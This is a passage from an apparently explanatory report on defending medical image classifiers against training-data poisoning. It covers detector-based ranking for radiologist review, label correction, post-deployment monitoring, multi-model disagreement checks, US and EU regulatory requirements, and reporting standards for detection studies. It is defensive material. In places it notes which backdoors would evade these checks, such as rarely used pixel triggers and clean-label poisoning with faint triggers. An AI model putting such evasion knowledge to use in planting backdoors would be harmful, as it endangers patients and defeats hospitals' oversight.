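Deleting the images a detector flags can increase the poisoning rate. In the *RPP* experiments on handwritten digits, a detector called ASSET flagged 33.3% of the poisoned images and 52.7% of the clean ones at an imbalance ratio of 100. Deleting every flagged image would have raised the poisoning rate by about 40%.

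A safer approach is to rank the images from most to least suspicious and have a radiologist review as many as time allows, starting at the top. The table shows how this might work for the same detector if the scores of clean and poisoned images follow normal distributions with equal spread and each review takes one minute.

| FPR | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Review time |
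|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 11,162 | 3.9% | 194 hours |
| 1% | 297 | 1,116 | 21% | 24 hours |
| 0.1% | 150 | 112 | 57% | 4 hours |

At the strictest threshold, the radiologist sees fewer than a third of the poisoned images. That may be enough to recognise a visible trigger, and the developer can then search the whole dataset for it.

The ranking should be separate for each finding. In one of Tamang's runs, 235 of 4,708 images were poisoned, all of them labeled "normal". The 235 images with the highest spectral ranks included only 31.1% of the poisoned ones, because Tamang merged the rankings for "normal" and "pneumonia". For hernia, ranking is unnecessary because a radiologist could review all 727 images in about 12 hours.

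### Reviewing the flagged images

The radiologist should read flagged and unflagged images mixed together, without knowing which are which. Both groups will contain some wrong labels. A much higher error rate among the flagged images would suggest tampering, though a detector may also flag accidental labeling errors.

Review can expose an altered label even if the trigger is invisible, but it cannot expose clean-label poisoning with a faint trigger.

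Correcting a false label may be better than deleting the image. When a radiograph contains the trigger but has its true label, the network learns from it to ignore the trigger, as in Wang, Yao and colleagues' repair experiments. The correction might not work if many poisoned images remain undetected, because the network would continue to learn the backdoor from them.

### Testing the model and monitoring it in use

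The developer then trains the final model and measures its miss rates on the clean set, for each finding and for patients of different ages and sexes. Kulkarni and colleagues' attacks, which targeted particular demographic groups, show that overall figures are not enough. A hospital can measure the same rates for a product it has bought.

Searching for triggers usually requires more access to the model. Xiang and colleagues' transferability test worked well on two-class models, but they did not try it on medical images. A model that passes may still contain a backdoor that the search was not designed to find.

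The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends comparing each updated version of a classifier with the old one and with the vendor's published figures. It also suggests a trial in "shadow mode", in which the new version scores real radiographs but nobody acts on the results. These checks could reveal that the classifier has become worse for some group of patients, but they would not reveal a pixel trigger that nobody has used yet.

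Once the classifier is in use, the hospital should keep comparing its predictions with later diagnoses, although this would probably miss a trigger that an attacker seldom uses. Privacy concerns may also limit this monitoring. According to Abtahi and colleagues, the main US and EU privacy laws allow some analysis across patients for healthcare operations and security, but most institutions avoid doing it at scale because of the compliance risk.

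If monitoring reveals a problem, the Council advises taking the system out of use and saving its weights, settings and logs before anyone repairs it. Saving the original model is especially important with a backdoor, because investigators can test it with suspected triggers that a repaired model may no longer respond to. The hospital also has to work out which patients' results may have been wrong.

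### Comparing several models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a framework called MEDLEY, in which a hospital runs several models on each radiograph and investigates unusual patterns of disagreement. For a pneumonia classifier, the hospital would compare the current version with the two previous ones and with other vendors' models. It would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients.

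Abtahi and colleagues describe the proposal as unvalidated. They leave open how many alerts it would produce, how many would be false, what it would cost to run, and how staff could distinguish poisoning from difficult cases or ordinary changes in a model.

A rough calculation suggests that comparing two models might catch a backdoor concentrated in one group of patients but miss one spread across all patients. Suppose the models disagree on 4% of 100,000 radiographs a year, which is within the 3 to 5% range that Abtahi and colleagues give for expert radiologists. They would then disagree on about 4,000 radiographs, with a standard deviation of about 62 from chance alone. An attacker who uses a trigger on 50 patients adds about 50 disagreements, too few to distinguish from chance variation. If a backdoor instead causes 50 extra disagreements in a group of 5,000 patients, that group's total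 rises from 200 to 250, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected total.

The method therefore seems better suited to detecting attacks on demographic groups than occasional use of a pixel trigger. However, a radiologist who read every disputed image would review the 50 triggered ones even if nobody recognised the attack.

The comparison also depends on the models having different weaknesses. If two vendors trained on the same poisoned public dataset or adapted the same foundation model, both products could give the same wrong answer. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a change is probably legitimate if different current models agree with each other but not with older versions. That conclusion would be wrong if all the current models had learned from the same poisoned data.

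They also suggest using models whose intermediate results people can check. Their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 landmarks and eight measurements, so tampering might produce anatomically impossible values. A chest X-ray program could similarly report the widths of the heart and chest to justify a finding of an enlarged heart. It is harder to see which measurements would justify a finding of pneumonia.

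### What do laws and official guidance require?

US and EU law require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, but neither appears to require a specific test for backdoors. Much of the detailed guidance on AI is not binding.

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. According to MedDeviceGuide, manufacturers must maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and supply a list of software components. This list would not reveal poisoned training images.

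The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on February 3, 2026. The guidance is nonbinding and, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, does not mandate specific technical measures.

The FDA published its more specific guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency planned to issue a final version. The security company Blue Goat Cyber still called it a draft on a page marked as reviewed on October 22, 2026.

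Manufacturers may face questions about poisoning even without a specific rule. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a dramatic increase in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of these questions concern products that never connect to the internet. The FDA also added AAMI CR515, a report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices, to its list of recognised standards in February 2026, according to Arnett, but recognition does not make a standard compulsory.

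The Health Sector Coordinating Council's voluntary guides recommend red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, for AI systems with high or critical risk. They recommend doing this before first use, after major updates and at least once a year. The listed tests include manipulating inputs and trying to extract patient data, but not searching for backdoors.

Many chest X-ray classifiers might not qualify for red teaming. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) rates decision support as medium risk if clinicians make the final decision, triage systems as high risk, and autonomous diagnosis without a physician's review as critical. The same classifier could therefore need more testing at a hospital that uses it to decide which X-rays are read first than at one where a radiologist checks every result.

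Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. The article does not specify a backdoor test or a minimum detection rate, so a provider might argue that strict control of its training data is enough.

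As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers can find the date that applies in the Act's current text.

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require poisoning tests before approval. A pass mark would be hard to set now, because no detector has a known error rate on full-size chest radiographs. Regulators could still ask for data records, miss rates for each finding and patient group, and the results of any backdoor tests the developer has run.

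### What should a detection study report?

| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of poisoned images and poisoning rate | A percentage alone does not show how many images an attacker would have to insert. |
| Contamination of each finding | Detectors can fail when contamination is very low or very high, whatever the overall poisoning rate. |
| Results for an unpoisoned model | In Tamang's chest X-ray experiment, an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer for only 2.9% of triggered images, so the backdoor caused nearly all the successes. |
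| The detector's false alarms on unpoisoned data | They can vary between training runs, as Tamang found on CIFAR-10, and an average would hide this. |
| Image resolution, and whether the trigger was added before or after resizing | Both affect whether the result would apply to full-size radiographs. |
| Results against an attacker who knows the detector | Good results against standard attacks may not hold for an attacker who adapts. |

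For multi-label data, the true- and false-positive rates should also be separate for each finding.

Studies should report results that a defender could obtain in practice. Tamang's program writes a summary for security staff that puts the strongest available result at the top. The published example begins with an AUROC of 1.000 and the detection of 100% of poisoned images when the program flags exactly as many images as the attacker poisoned, a number a hospital would not know. Tamang explains this in the paper, but the summary does not include the warning. Reporting the number of correct and false flags at a threshold fixed in advance would give the hospital a better idea of what to expect.
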